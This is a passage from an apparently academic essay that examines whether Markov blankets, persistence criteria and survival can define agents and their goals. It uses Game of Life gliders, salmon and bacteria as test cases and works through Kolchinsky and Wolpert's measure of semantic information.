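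Friston's simulation of a "primordial soup" shows where such premises enter. Its particles interact over short distances through mechanical and electrochemical forces. At the end of the run, Friston records which particles affect which electrochemically and treats the eight most densely connected ones as internal. He then traces their parents, children and co-parents to obtain the blanket. This shell looks like a cell membrane. But as Bruineberg and colleagues note, Friston ignores the mechanical forces without explanation and chooses the inside before he finds the blanket. In their example network of twenty variables, choosing a different variable as the inside produces a different blanket.

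The treatment of co-parents also affects what counts as acting. Suppose a leg muscle and the slope of the ground together determine the position of a foot. If the muscle is internal, the foot's position is its child and the slope is a co-parent. The procedure used for the soup groups co-parents with children, which makes the slope one of the entity's active states. The 2013 paper's verbal definition makes the slope sensory if external states affect it and active otherwise, so an unchanging slope would count as active. Bruineberg and colleagues found that several later papers leave out co-parents.

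Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, argues that biological agents have multiple, changeable boundaries, and takes this to support the view that minds can extend into the body and the world. This is a reasonable position about minds, but it makes an entity's sensors and actuators depend on which of its boundaries one considers. *The Markov blankets of life* keeps the Markov blanket as the boundary but distinguishes mere active inference from adaptive active inference. It holds that only the adaptive kind makes autonomous organisation possible, so on this view too, having a blanket is not enough to make something an autonomous agent.

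### Two gliders in one state

Gliders are hard to divide into fixed sets of variables. Friston's 2013 account requires the pattern of dependence around a blanket to change slowly compared with the states themselves. By this standard, a candle flame has no blanket, because gas molecules leaving its surface destroy any pattern of interactions almost at once. A glider has a similar problem if the variables are grid cells, because it keeps moving to new cells.

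An obvious remedy is to describe the glider by its own state, such as its shape and position, instead of by particular cells. Biehl's *Gliders and similar phenomena in (categorical) systems theory* considers doing this by splitting the Game of Life into two machines, a glider and an environment, each of which takes the other's output as its input. Together they would have to reproduce the whole grid. This requires a function that takes any state of the grid and returns the state of the glider.

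The following grid shows why no such function exists:

```
. # . . . . .
. . # . . . .
# # # . . . .
. . . . . . .
. . . . . . .
. . . . # . #
. . . . . # #
. . . . . # .
```

In 17 steps, the glider at the top left will have the same shape and position as the glider at the bottom right has now. If the grid contained only one of these patterns, the function would have to return it as the glider's state, because the two are earlier and later states of the same glider. The grid above contains both, so there are two equally good answers, and the function can return only one.

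A rule such as "return the glider furthest to the top left" would return only one glider, but not always the same one. If a collision destroyed the rear glider, the rule would switch to the front one.

One possible solution is to let the labels move. A cell of the grid could be internal at one step, part of the blanket at the next and external after that, with the blanket's position counting as part of its state. One could mark a particular glider at the start and follow it from step to step, so that the two gliders in the grid are told apart by their histories. Biehl shows that no function of the present grid alone can determine the boundary, and this method answers his argument by making the boundary depend on the past as well.

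However, something still has to place the first mark, and the tracking rule has to specify what happens in collisions. Biehl had already noted in his thesis that Friston's blanket, at least as formulated in 2013, has this problem of matching structures between time steps. Moving labels can therefore maintain a boundary once an entity criterion has identified the entity, but they don't replace the criterion.

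Movement also complicates the distinction between sensing and acting. A grasshopper may jump left or right, so no fixed list of places contains its surface in both cases. *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* presents Sam Eisenstat's argument against using Markov blankets for agent boundaries. According to a later note on the post, the argument relied on an unnecessary assumption that a blanket must relate neatly to a causal model. Without that assumption, one can define a variable such as "the state of the grasshopper's surface, wherever it is", which may well satisfy the independence condition. But the sensory and active labels come from the direction of influence, so loosening the tie to the causal model means finding another way to establish which changes in this variable come from inside and which come from outside.

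### Choosing the boundary by the goal

All these proposals try to find the boundary before they consider goals. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) reverses the order. It starts with many possible ways to divide a system into agent and environment. In each division, the two sides interact only through *ports*, which are functions of their states. Each side's next state depends on its own present state and the other side's port. Like infiltration and exfiltration, this condition concerns the next step, so a shared past does not violate it.

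Fagan then identifies the agent as the smallest boundary that maximises two efficiencies. The first, which he calls intelligence, is the goal-directed work the agent achieves per unit of information it irreversibly processes. The second is the goal-directed work it achieves per unit of information it preserves internally. He measures this work by comparing what happens in the environment with what would have happened, from the same starting conditions, if the boundary had been passive. This excludes events that would have occurred anyway. He then uses a mathematical operator to isolate the part of the agent's effect that is relevant to the goal.

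This procedure avoids circularity if the operator comes from outside, as it does when an engineer specifies a task. Given the goal, one can choose among the candidate boundaries, though a different goal may produce a different boundary. For example, a walking stick might belong to the agent when the goal is to cross a room but not when the goal is to remember a name.

If the goal is supposed to come from the entity, the definition is circular, because the boundary depends on the goal and the goal depends on the boundary. This need not be fatal, since one could look for consistent pairs, in which the goal selects the boundary and the entity inside that boundary has the goal. But there may be several such pairs. Suppose the goal of keeping a particular cell alive selects the cell, and the goal of keeping its colony alive selects the colony. Both pairs are consistent, even when the colony survives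 by letting the cell die.

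## Why survival is taken for the goal, and where the inference fails

Treating survival as the goal seems to avoid a circular definition, in which the goal determines what counts as the entity and the entity determines the goal. A persistence criterion already divides a system's configurations into those that contain the entity and those that do not. If existing counts as success and not existing as failure, the criterion also gives the entity a goal. Nobody has to set this goal, as someone sets a thermostat, and it does not depend on an observer's preferences. It also applies to entities unlike any known organism.

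Survival also seems to be the right kind of standard. In a podcast interview, the philosopher Kathryn Nave explains the appeal of a standard that depends on what an individual is but not on what it decides (Brain Inspired, *BI 242 Kathryn Nave*, 2026). A person can be wrong about the body temperature they need and die as a result, and so can a creature that needs a different temperature. Barandiaran and colleagues required that an agent be able to fail by its own norm, and every organism can fail to stay alive.

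### Essential variables, own interests and surprise

Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, traces one version of this idea to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. In 1956, Ashby proposed that an organism survives as long as certain *essential variables*, such as body temperature or blood sugar, stay within physiological limits, which makes survival a form of stability. He also built a machine called the homeostat. Whenever its essential variables went too far out of range, it reorganised itself at random until they were stable again.

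Ashby wanted to explain behaviour like the homeostat's, which seems aimed at keeping its variables in range, without mentioning purposes. In his view, a pendulum coming to rest "selects" its equilibrium in the same sense as an organism does, and the organism is only more complex. So Ashby provides a way to describe survival precisely, but he doesn't argue that survival is anyone's goal.

Another version comes from the stricter definitions of agency that Biehl mentions, which require an agent's goals to be in its own interest. An agent could have many interests besides survival, such as food, comfort or offspring. But a persistence criterion covers only existence, so anyone who derives an entity's interests from the criterion alone may choose survival merely because the formalism can express no other interest.

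The third version comes from Friston's free energy principle. The surprise of a state x is −log₂ p(x), so a state a system occupies half the time has a surprise of 1 bit, and one it occupies a thousandth of the time has about 10 bits. Nave quotes Friston's advice to living things: "avoid surprises and you will last longer". If the states in which an organism is dead or dying are improbable for it, it stays alive by keeping to probable states.

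Nave points out that this can easily become a tautology. Saying that an organism must avoid states in which it does not exist is true but useless, and by the time the organism could be surprised by its own death, it would be too late to act. A more substantial claim is that an organism's states vary but keep returning to the same small set, with probabilities that stay fixed throughout its life.

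This claim could be false, and growth and metamorphosis suggest it is. A caterpillar enters new states when it becomes a butterfly. If the probabilities are based on its own past, it has done something very surprising and survived. Basing them instead on the usual life cycle of its species would make the change unsurprising. But a salmon's final journey to spawn and die would then be unsurprising too, and avoiding surprise would not be the same as staying alive.

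### How many configurations preserve a glider

The glider is a good test case because its limits come from how its own parts are organised and work together. Beer and colleagues call such limits *intrinsic*, and call limits that a modeller sets by hand *extrinsic*. Only an entity that can fall apart into something more basic can have intrinsic limits. A glider meets this condition because the cells of the grid remain when it breaks up.

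Beer and colleagues consider a block of 78 cells. The glider and its dead edge take up 22 of them, 24 more surround it, and an outer ring contains the remaining 32. The block has 2⁷⁸ possible configurations. From the interactions that a glider can survive, Beer and colleagues calculate how many configurations belong to each of three groups:

| Configuration | Number |
|---|---|
| Contains a central glider that lasts to the next step (the interior) | 183,360,743,800,832 |
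| Contains a central glider that perishes at the next step (the boundary) | 143,876,619,822,432,256 |
| Contains no central glider | 302,231,310,843,676,727,443,456 |

The viability region consists of the interior and the boundary. About one configuration in 2.1 million belongs to this region, and about 0.13% of the configurations in it preserve the glider.

This percentage is a share of configurations, not a glider's chance of survival. The two would be the same if each of the 56 cells around the glider were independently live with probability one half, but many grids are much emptier. If each cell is instead live with probability 1%, independently of the others, all 56 are dead 57% of the time. A glider with nothing around it always lasts to the next step, so the glider's chance of surviving that step is at least 57%.

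Beer, in *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* (2020), shows how much the formation and survival of gliders depend on their surroundings. He filled 100-by-100 grids at random and counted the gliders at each step. When between 20% and 60% of the cells started live, the number of gliders rose until about step 60 and then fell slowly over thousands of steps. Gliders form only at intermediate densities, but they last only where the grid is fairly sparse. Some gliders persisted indefinitely in two narrow ranges of starting density, which Beer interprets as a compromise between the two requirements.

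The glider also has no fixed list of essential variables. According to Beer and colleagues, the cells that matter for its survival depend on the change it is undergoing, and they include cells of the environment. So a few of the glider's own cells cannot simply serve as its essential variables, as blood sugar and body temperature do in Ashby's account.

### Persistence as automatic success

An entity that exists now can still fail to continue, as a glider in a boundary configuration will, so survival is a standard that an entity can fail to meet. But it can fail only once, because failing ends it. Any entity we find after a thousand steps has therefore never failed. This is not evidence that survival is its goal, because we would not have found the entity if it had failed.

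Beer's random grids show how such a record can come about. Nearly all the gliders that appear by chance at the start are destroyed in the first step. Most of the others survive because their surroundings don't affect how they develop. When more than about 45% of the cells are live, most survivors come from a class of surroundings that does change the glider, but even at its peak this class produces only about a hundredth as many survivors as the surroundings that have no effect. So the survivors are mostly undisturbed gliders, and they don't respond to danger any better than the ones that were destroyed.

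Persistence alone would also make a granite boulder a more successful agent than a bacterium. One could reply that the boulder does nothing to sustain itself. But then the evidence for a goal would be the bacterium's behavior, not its persistence, and we would still have to show that it behaves this way in order to survive.

Biehl's spatiotemporal patterns make it even harder to treat survival as an achievement. A pattern that covers ten time steps exists at all ten whenever it occurs, and a pattern that covered eleven would be a different entity. Saying that an entity could have survived longer therefore means comparing it with another entity that starts in the same way. The longer entity does not score higher on complete local integration just for being longer, since an unchanging bit gets the same score however long it lasts.

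### No better or worse inside the region

An agent can do better or worse at most goals without ceasing to exist. A viability region does not rank the glider's sixteen shapes and orientations or its directions of travel. Ashby's limits likewise do not distinguish between temperatures within the permitted range. According to Nave, the philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo similarly argued that self-production alone yields only an all-or-nothing norm of continued existence, and he added self-regulation to the account to allow for degrees.

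The difference between the interior and the boundary is a kind of ranking, because it is presumably better for a glider to have more than one step left. We could extend the ranking by measuring how far each configuration is from the boundary, but we would need a suitable measure of distance. Counting the cells that would have to change does not work well, because a glider in an empty grid can last forever, yet a single extra live cell in the wrong place would destroy it at the next step.

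A more promising option is to rank states by how long the entity will last. This uses the system's dynamics as well as the region, but it still leaves open how to compare uncertain lifetimes. Suppose an entity can go to one of two places. In the safe place it will certainly last 10 more steps. In the risky place it has an equal chance of lasting 1 step or 100. The risky place gives it a longer life on average (50.5 steps), but the safe place gives it a better chance of lasting at least 5 steps (100% rather than 50%). Both rankings are about survival, and the persistence criterion provides no basis for choosing between them.

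Someone could choose a time span and a measure and call the result the entity's goal. That may be useful for many purposes, but the goal would then depend on who made the choice. Survival was attractive as a goal because it seemed not to depend on anyone's choice.

### Limits and targets

An entity can have limits beyond which it stops existing without having a target. A target is something that behaviour adjusts to reach, so when something pushes the entity off course, its behaviour tends to bring it back.

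Beer and colleagues note that a simulated organism may recover after reaching an extrinsic limit, but a glider cannot recover after reaching its boundary. A modeller draws an extrinsic limit separately from the equations that govern the system. At some points on the limit the equations push the system out, but at others they pull it back in or carry it along the edge. The glider's boundary, by contrast, consists of the configurations that destroy it at the next step.

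It might still steer away earlier if it could detect the danger, but the limit depends partly on the outer ring of cells, which it cannot sense. Beer and colleagues contrast this with Di Paolo's description of organisms that can tell whether they are approaching the limits of their viability.

An entity can stay within its limits without sensing them. Beer and colleagues cite earlier models in which an agent stays alive by responding to something that usually correlates with the variables its survival depends on, although such behaviour may be more fragile. For example, an animal that seeks out sweet food can get enough energy without measuring how much it has left.

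So the glider's inability to sense the outer ring does not by itself show that it lacks the goal of survival. A stronger reason to think it lacks this goal is that nothing in its responses favours survival. For example, certain surroundings turn it round whether the new path is clear or leads straight into another pattern.

A system can also have a target that its survival does not depend on. A pendulum returns to its resting position after a push, but it would be the same pendulum if it stayed somewhere else. If returning to equilibrium is enough to count as having a goal, then a pendulum has a goal other than survival.

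### Organisms that die for something else

Some organisms regularly act in ways that end their lives. Sockeye salmon stop eating when they return to fresh water, use up their reserves on the way upriver, spawn, and die within weeks. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually leaves its sting behind and dies of the injury. The salmon's death is especially hard to explain as a failed attempt to stay alive, because it is a normal part of the life cycle and results from elaborate, well-organised behaviour.

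The usual reply is that the salmon acts for the benefit of its lineage, and the bee for that of its colony. This is a very plausible explanation of how the behaviour evolved, because natural selection can favour a fatal journey if the fish that make it leave more offspring, and a fatal sting if it protects a colony full of relatives. But the claim was that an entity's goal is its own survival. If the salmon acts for the survival of its lineage, it is a counterexample.

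To avoid this, one could say that the lineage is the agent and the salmon only a part of it. The idea of an entity doesn't rule this out, and Krakauer and colleagues explicitly allow individuals to contain other individuals. But a lineage or colony is a different entity from its members, so we would need to show that it meets the persistence criterion, and then that it perceives and acts. This may be possible for a bee colony, whose members exchange signals and jointly control the temperature of the hive. It is harder for a salmon lineage, because most of its members are dead when any one of them swims upriver.

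We also have to choose the larger entity before we look at the result. If we identify the beneficiary by asking what survived because of an action, the claim that all action aims at survival can never be shown to be false. Some fungi make the ants they infect climb a plant and bite into it. The ant dies there, and the fungus grows out of its body and spreads its spores. The climb helps the fungus survive, but we would say that the fungus changed the ant's behaviour, not that the ant aimed to help the fungus. We therefore already distinguish between what an action benefits and whose goal it serves.

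A more modest reply is that survival is one of the salmon's goals and reproduction sometimes outweighs it. This fits the behaviour well, but a persistence criterion does not establish that reproduction is a goal or how much weight it has. The entity's structure would therefore no longer be enough to derive its goals.

### Systems that must keep rebuilding themselves

The best case for deriving a goal from existence relies on the particular way organisms exist. Nave, in *A Drive to Survive* (2025), objects that the free energy principle applies to any stable inanimate system and so cannot explain why living things have purposes. Some of its supporters have responded by using it to argue that there are no distinctively biological purposes. Nave thinks the principle's generality shows that it fails to capture the instability and unpredictability that set organisms apart from ordinary machines,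 not that the two are the same in kind.

Nave's thesis illustrates the difference with the control centre of Britain's electricity grid, which matches supply to demand. The centre runs on electricity, so it depends to some extent on its own success. If it loses power it stops, but its chips and wires remain, and it can resume when the power returns. A bacterium that runs out of energy also loses its structure, because its enzymes and membrane constantly break down and only its own metabolism can replace them.

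This contrast rests on *constraint closure*, an idea Nave takes from Maël Montévil, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio. A constraint is a structure that channels a process and so makes something happen that otherwise would not. Nave's example in the Brain Inspired interview is a channel that restricts water flowing downhill so that it can turn a wheel. The enzymes in a cell constrain chemical reactions, but unlike the water channel, they depend on the processes they constrain, because these processes help to rebuild them. The thesis concludes that only systems of this kind can truly have their own existence as the goal of what they do.

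This avoids some of the earlier problems. A boulder persists but does not rebuild itself, so its persistence no longer automatically counts as success. A pendulum does not qualify just because it returns to rest. Nave also does not equate survival with staying the same. In the interview, she says an organism needs to keep some things stable in order to change, and should tolerate as much variation as it can because this prepares it for new situations.

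Gliders probably do not qualify, although their network of processes is closed. Beer notes that patterns in the Game of Life can persist indefinitely in an empty grid, but comparable systems in a more realistic physics would need a flow of energy and material. Beer also tried a version in which some cells are held on or off from outside. In one case, a single cell that is always on supports a pattern that would otherwise collapse. The pattern does nothing to obtain the cell it needs, whereas a bacterium takes in what it needs through its own activity. This is why Nave's argument is about more than dependence on a supply.

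Dormancy makes the contrast with machines less sharp. Some bacteria form spores that can last for years with almost no metabolism and start growing again when conditions improve, much as the control centre starts up again when the power returns. Nave could reply that a spore also decays in the end and that only an active cell can repair the damage. But the control centre's chips and wires eventually decay too, so the difference would then be partly in how long each structure lasts without maintenance.

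Even for an active bacterium, knowing what keeps it in existence is not enough to establish what it is trying to do. It needs food to continue existing, whatever anyone else wants. But this would be true whether or not continued existence were its goal, so it does not show that the bacterium has that goal. Nave has a good argument against the view that all such goals are projections of our own purposes. Anyone who holds this view would have to explain what is so special about us that we have purposes to project. If this argument works, it shows that some systems have goals of their own, but not that survival is the goal they have.

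The salmon is a serious problem for Nave if she means that everything an organism does is for the sake of its continued existence. It is less of a problem for a weaker claim, also in her thesis, that a bacterium has something it could in principle learn to care about. On this reading, a living thing can have interests only because it must keep rebuilding itself. Nave suggests that evolution, learning and social life could lead from the basic goal of survival to activities such as dancing and climbing mountains. But explaining where a goal came from does not establish what the goal is now, and a climber may knowingly risk death to reach a summit.

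### Survival as a means

Survival is a *final goal* for an agent that values staying alive for its own sake, and a means for an agent that stays alive because this helps it achieve something else. Both kinds of agent can behave the same way for a long time, because most goals take time and an agent usually has to stay alive while it works on them.

Suppose we want to know which of these applies to a salmon, and that we can describe its behaviour in terms of goals at all. The two hypotheses agree about some situations but not others:

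| Situation | Survival is the final goal | Survival is a means to spawning |
|---|---|---|
| A bear is standing in the river | avoid the bear | avoid the bear |
| Spawning will be fatal, but turning back will not | turn back | spawn |
| A bear approaches after spawning | escape | no reason to escape, unless the eggs still need guarding |

We therefore cannot infer that survival is the final goal of salmon from the fact that they avoid bears on the way upriver. The same problem arises whenever we infer a goal of survival from self-preserving behaviour. To tell whether survival is an agent's final goal or a means to another, we need cases where the agent can achieve something else only by giving up its life, or where it has nothing left to do but stay alive.

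Most observations of an entity that maintains itself are compatible with many final goals. A persistence criterion cannot distinguish between these goals because it depends only on whether the entity continues to exist. Beer and colleagues say that once a system has crossed the limit of its viability, questions about its goals become meaningless. This makes existence a condition for pursuing a goal, but the goal itself can concern a time when the agent no longer exists, as with salmon, whose eggs hatch months after both parents are dead.

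## Measuring the information an entity needs to survive

Even if survival is not an entity's goal, we can ask what information it needs to survive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) define a measure of this information in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*. They distinguish *syntactic information*, any statistical correlation between an entity and its environment, from *semantic information*, the part of that correlation the entity needs to stay in existence. If this works, it separates the differences that matter to an entity from those that merely affect it, which the broad definition of perception does not do.

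### Existence as low entropy

The method starts with a world that someone has already divided into an entity X and an environment Y. At time 0, a joint distribution p(x₀, y₀) gives the probability of each combination of their states. The world's rule then runs until a chosen time τ. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define the entity's *viability* as the negative entropy of its state at that time:

V = −S(X_τ) = Σ p(x_τ) log₂ p(x_τ)

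V reaches its maximum, 0, when the entity's final state is certain. Entropy is a property of a probability distribution, so V describes a range of possible entities rather than a single individual.

Entropy is relevant to survival because living configurations are extremely rare. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that the atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium have about 2^46,000,000 times as many possible arrangements as living ones. If the final state could be almost anything, it is therefore very unlikely to be a living one. For a small set A of living configurations within the set X of all configurations, the probability of being alive is at most about

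(log|X| − S) / (log|X| − log|A|)

Low entropy is necessary for a high chance of survival but not sufficient, because a dead entity's state can also be highly predictable. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge this, and add that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so V does not measure whether an entity keeps its identity. One could instead use the probability that the entity is in a living configuration, but this requires a list of those configurations, which nobody has for a bacterium.

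### Scrambling what the entity knows

To find out whether information helps an entity survive, Kolchinsky and Wolpert remove the information and see what happens. They keep the probabilities of the entity's states and of the environment's states, but break the connection between them:

p̂(x₀, y₀) = p(x₀) × p(y₀)

They then run the same rule from both starting distributions. The *value of information* is the viability lost through scrambling:

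ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

Suppose an organism has time to search one of two places before it starves, and food is equally likely to be in either. The organism has one bit of memory, which matches the food's location. If it finds the food, it ends up in a single living configuration. Otherwise it ends up in one of 1,024 equally likely dead configurations.

With its memory intact, the organism always survives, so its final entropy is 0. After scrambling, its memory is right only half the time. The final state is then the living one with probability 1/2 and each dead one with probability 1/2,048, which gives an entropy of ½ × 1 + ½ × 11 = 6 bits. The value of the information is therefore 0 − (−6) = 6 bits. Two other organisms with the same memory but different behaviour get different results:

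| What the organism does | Survival, intact | Survival, scrambled | V, intact | V, scrambled | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| goes where it remembers food | 100% | 50% | 0 | −6 | 6 bits |
| goes to the other place | 0% | 50% | −10 | −6 | −4 bits |
| ignores its memory and tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | −6 | −6 | 0 bits |

All three have one bit of information about the food, so a correlation measure alone cannot distinguish them. The negative value in the second row is an advantage of the approach, because an account of meaning should allow for information that an entity uses badly.

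The value depends heavily on the number of dead configurations. With 2²⁰ of them, the value of the first organism's information would be 11 bits, although its chances of survival would be unchanged. With only one, the second organism's certain death would be as predictable as the first one's certain survival, and both would get a value of +1 bit. This last case is artificial, because real organisms have vastly more dead configurations than living ones, but it shows that V measures predictability, which is only a stand-in for being alive.

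Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the same test to compare rocks, hurricanes and birds. Rocks have high viability because they change slowly. Swapping rocks between fields barely changes how many crumble to dust within a year, so their correlations with their surroundings have almost no value. A hurricane needs a warm ocean and a cold atmosphere, but moving it to another place with both makes little difference to its survival over an hour. A bird that has hidden food for the year is more likely to die if we put it in a different forest. Unlike a persistence score, the value of information distinguishes an entity that merely lasts from one whose survival depends on a match between its state and its environment.

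### Counting the useful bits

The full scramble shows that some information matters, but not which information. Suppose the first organism also remembers whether it rained yesterday, which has no bearing on its survival. It now has two bits of information, but scrambling the memory of rain does not reduce its chance of surviving.

To handle such cases, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use partial scrambles. A function φ sorts the environment's states into groups, and the intervention removes whatever the entity knows about differences within a group:

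p̂(x₀ | y₀) = p(x₀ | φ(y₀))

If every state has its own group, nothing changes. If all states share one group, the result is the full scramble. Among all the groupings that leave viability exactly as it was, one chooses the grouping that preserves the least mutual information. The amount preserved is the entity's semantic information:

S_stored = minimum of I(X₀; φ(Y₀)), over all φ with V(scrambled by φ) = V(actual)

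For the organism that remembers the rain, the best grouping keeps the food's location and drops the weather, so one of its two bits of information is semantic. The organism that swims to the place without food also has one bit of semantic information, because scrambling changes its viability, though for the better. The amount of semantic information therefore measures how much information affects survival, and only the value of the information shows whether the effect is good.

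Kolchinsky and Wolpert simulated a slightly more complex case. An agent starts in the middle of a row of five locations, knows which one contains food, and can eat from one location away. It starves if it does not eat within five steps. Its initial information is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, but only 1.37 bits are semantic. The agent can eat food in any of the three middle locations without moving, so it does not need to know which of them holds the food.

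This grouping resembles Biehl and Polani's sensor partition but is coarser. It can merge environments that affect the entity differently, as long as the entity would survive equally well without distinguishing them. It also does not require first dividing the entity into sensors, actuators and interior.

The measure can also be used to compare the energy an agent gains from information with the energy needed to acquire it. At temperature T, acquiring one bit generally takes at least k_B T ln 2 of work, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a hamburger containing a million joules of energy in one of two places. Without the bit that locates it, an agent with time to visit only one place gets half a million fewer joules on average. At room temperature, that is more than 10²⁶ times the minimum work needed to acquire the bit.

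### Information acquired on the way

The information so far is *stored*, meaning that the entity has it at time 0, as the bird does. A bacterium that follows a chemical gradient instead keeps taking new measurements. For this *observed* information, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use transfer entropy, which adds up what the environment contributes to the entity's next state at each step:

T = Σ I(X_{t+1}; Y_t | X_t), for t = 0 to τ − 1

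Each term of the transfer entropy is identical to nC, the environmentally determined individuality of Krakauer and colleagues. Scrambling the transfer entropy leaves the starting distribution unchanged but alters the dynamics, so that the entity responds only to the group φ(Y_t) and not to the environment's exact state. The environment responds to the entity as before. Observed semantic information is the least transfer entropy that preserves full viability. An organism that starts without knowing where the food is, looks for it and then walks to it has no stored semantic information but one bit of observed semantic information.

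However, this does not fully separate sensing from being pushed. Suppose an entity sits in water that is permanently clean or permanently poisoned, each with probability 1/2. Poisoned water kills the entity with probability 1/2 at each step, and the entity can do nothing about it. After two steps, all the entities in clean water and a quarter of those in poisoned water are alive, or 62.5% overall. A full scramble exposes every entity to the average risk of 25% at each step, so only 56.25% survive.

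If there are again one living and 1,024 dead configurations, scrambling lowers viability by about 0.66 bits. With only two kinds of water, no partial scramble is possible, so all of the transfer entropy, about 0.55 bits, counts as semantic information. Yet the entity has used no information. Scrambling harms these entities only because it ends the good luck of those in clean water. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a high level of semantic information is necessary for life but perhaps not sufficient, and this case supports their caution.

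### A forager with a noisy sensor

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, including Kolchinsky, later applied the idea to a standard ecological model in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (2023). They simulated a forager that crosses a square at constant speed and burns fuel as it goes. Food appears at random places and decays. When an item comes within sensing range, the forager turns towards it and keeps going until it has collected some food. It dies when it runs out of fuel.

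The researchers degraded the forager's aim by adding a random error of up to 180° × η in either direction, where η runs from 0 (perfect aim) to 1 (random aim). Each detection then conveys log₂(1/η) bits. They did 10,000 runs at each of 200 values of η and measured viability as average lifetime instead of negative entropy.

Up to a point, noise made almost no difference. Beyond it, lifetimes fell sharply. Sowinski and colleagues call this point the *semantic threshold* and derive it from the geometry of the forager. If r is the distance at which the forager can collect food and R the distance at which it can sense it, the threshold is

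log₂ [ π / arcsin(r/R) ]

In the main simulations, R was four times r, so the forager could still collect the food if its aim was off by less than about 14.5°. This put the threshold at about 3.6 bits per detection. An extra bit helped most near this threshold. With less information, the forager still missed much of its food, and with more, it aimed more precisely than it needed to.

The threshold does not depend on the forager's speed or metabolism, and it appeared in the same place with three other search strategies. The shape of the curve stayed the same when the researchers replaced average lifetime with percentiles of the lifetime distribution. Different ways of comparing uncertain lifetimes can rank options differently, but in this model they give the same result for how much information is enough.

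Much of the forager's survival also did not depend on information. According to the paper's formula, a forager that started with half a tank and aimed at random would last, on average, 0.83 times as long as a full tank lasts. It would last 0.5 times as long if it found no food, so it found a good deal of food by accident.

The experiment departs from the 2018 definition, which requires viability to stay exactly the same. Even small errors make the forager travel slightly further, so every bit of information affects viability, and a perfect sensor conveys infinitely many bits. Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Information in MC*, therefore allow a small loss of viability, which they set at 10%.

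Brand and colleagues applied this version to a simulated bacterium that looks for nutrients from a moving source. The bacterium counts the nutrients around it, on a scale from 0 to 9, and keeps its direction unless the count falls or is zero. They capped this count and recorded how many bacteria survived 200 steps. A cap of three was enough to stay within the 10% margin when nutrients were scarce, and a cap of four when they were more plentiful. They explain that low caps are a bigger handicap in rich surroundings because the sensor saturates and can no longer detect changes in concentration.

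### The division and the time span

All these calculations require an entity to be specified first. Kolchinsky and Wolpert assume that the division between entity and environment stays fixed until τ, and leave moving divisions, such as those needed for growing systems, to future work. The measure therefore does not yet apply to a glider described as a set of cells, even if a persistence criterion identifies it as an entity.

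In *Exo-Daisy World*, Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank (2024) model a planet with four variables: the area covered by black daisies, the area covered by white daisies, the temperature, and the brightness of the star. These variables can be divided between an agent and an environment in 14 ways, so the researchers have to choose one. They choose the daisies as the agent because this seems most natural, and measure viability as the share of habitable land that the daisies cover.

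In the model, viability rises with the mutual information between daisies and environment, with sharp increases at about 2.5 and 3.5 bits. But the researchers omit the scrambling step, which is computationally infeasible for all but the smallest systems, so they claim only an analogue of a semantic threshold. Because daisies also change the planet's temperature, we cannot tell without scrambling whether the correlation helps them flourish or results from their flourishing.

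The time span matters just as much. The bird's memory of its hidden food has little value over an hour but a lot over a year. Over a thousand years it has none, because the bird will be dead either way. For humans, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest a span between 100 milliseconds, our fastest reaction time, and 100 years.

They also propose making these choices less subjective by searching for the divisions, time spans and starting distributions that give the highest semantic information. A physical system would then be an agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information. They leave open which of their measures to maximise, and the choice could change the verdict on, for example, the organism that always goes to the wrong place. Maximising over starting distributions could also select circumstances that an entity never encounters.

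### Replacing survival with another standard

The scrambling procedure also works with standards other than survival, because one can replace V with any other function of the outcome and repeat the calculation. Suppose an organism knows where to find food and where to find a mate. If the standard is staying alive for the next week, its knowledge of the food is semantic. If the standard is mating today, its knowledge of the mate is semantic, and its knowledge of the food may not be.

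Later applications have made such substitutions. In *Synthetic Cells Extract Semantic Information From Their Environment*, Ruzzante, Del Moro and Magarini (2023) simulated artificial cells that detect a signal from cancer cells and respond by making a drug. In *Semantic Information as a Measure of Synthetic Cells' Knowledge of the Environment*, Del Moro and Magarini (2024) treat a synthetic cell's functioning as a proxy for its existence. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) goes further and defines semantic information as what a system needs to achieve its goal or maintain its existence. This is reasonable in engineering, but the goal of delivering a drug belongs to the designer.

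Biologists often use population growth as the standard. *The Physics of Life* describes research on the "fitness value of information", which measures how much a cue about the environment can raise a population's growth rate, and treats it as a special kind of semantic information. This standard can conflict with that of individual survival. If a salmon would live longer at sea without the information that guides it to its home river, that information has negative value for its own survival but positive value for its population's growth.

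Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, drops the standard. He scrambles information, measures how much the distribution of the world's future states changes, and divides by the number of bits scrambled. One example is the Buddha's teachings, which changed the world enormously but may have made little difference to how long the Buddha or his family line survived. This is a good objection to equating meaning with survival value. However, Bartlett's measure is never negative, so it does not distinguish between using information well and using it badly. An organism that walks towards food and one that walks away from it can both score highly. The measure covers any influence the information has on the world, much as the broad definition of perception covers any influence the world has on the entity.

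Sowinski and colleagues call viability "endogenously defined", and *The Physics of Life* likewise denies that it is an externally imposed utility function. The 2018 paper says more candidly that the scientist who analyses the system chooses the viability function. Both descriptions are partly right. The dynamics determine how long a forager lives, but someone has to choose average lifetime as the standard.

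Kolchinsky and Wolpert give three reasons for using a viability function rather than a utility function. A viability function applies to any physical system, from a rock to a galaxy, whereas utility functions usually suit one particular situation. To pursue almost any goal over time, an agent must continue to exist, so viability captures something that nearly all utility functions share. Finally, it may be possible to derive the viability function objectively, for example from the states that the entity and its environment tend to settle into.

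The argument from shared goals is the strongest of these, and it justifies a useful but limited measure. Information about food and predators matters to most agents, whatever they are trying to do. But survival in this argument is a means to other goals, so the argument gives no reason to call the rest of an agent's information meaningless. A climber's knowledge of the route to a summit has no semantic value by this measure if the climber would have lived just as long at home, and negative value if the route is dangerous. Deriving the viability function from the dynamics would not change this, because it would only establish which of the climber's states count as being alive.

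## Norms from self-regulation and from habits

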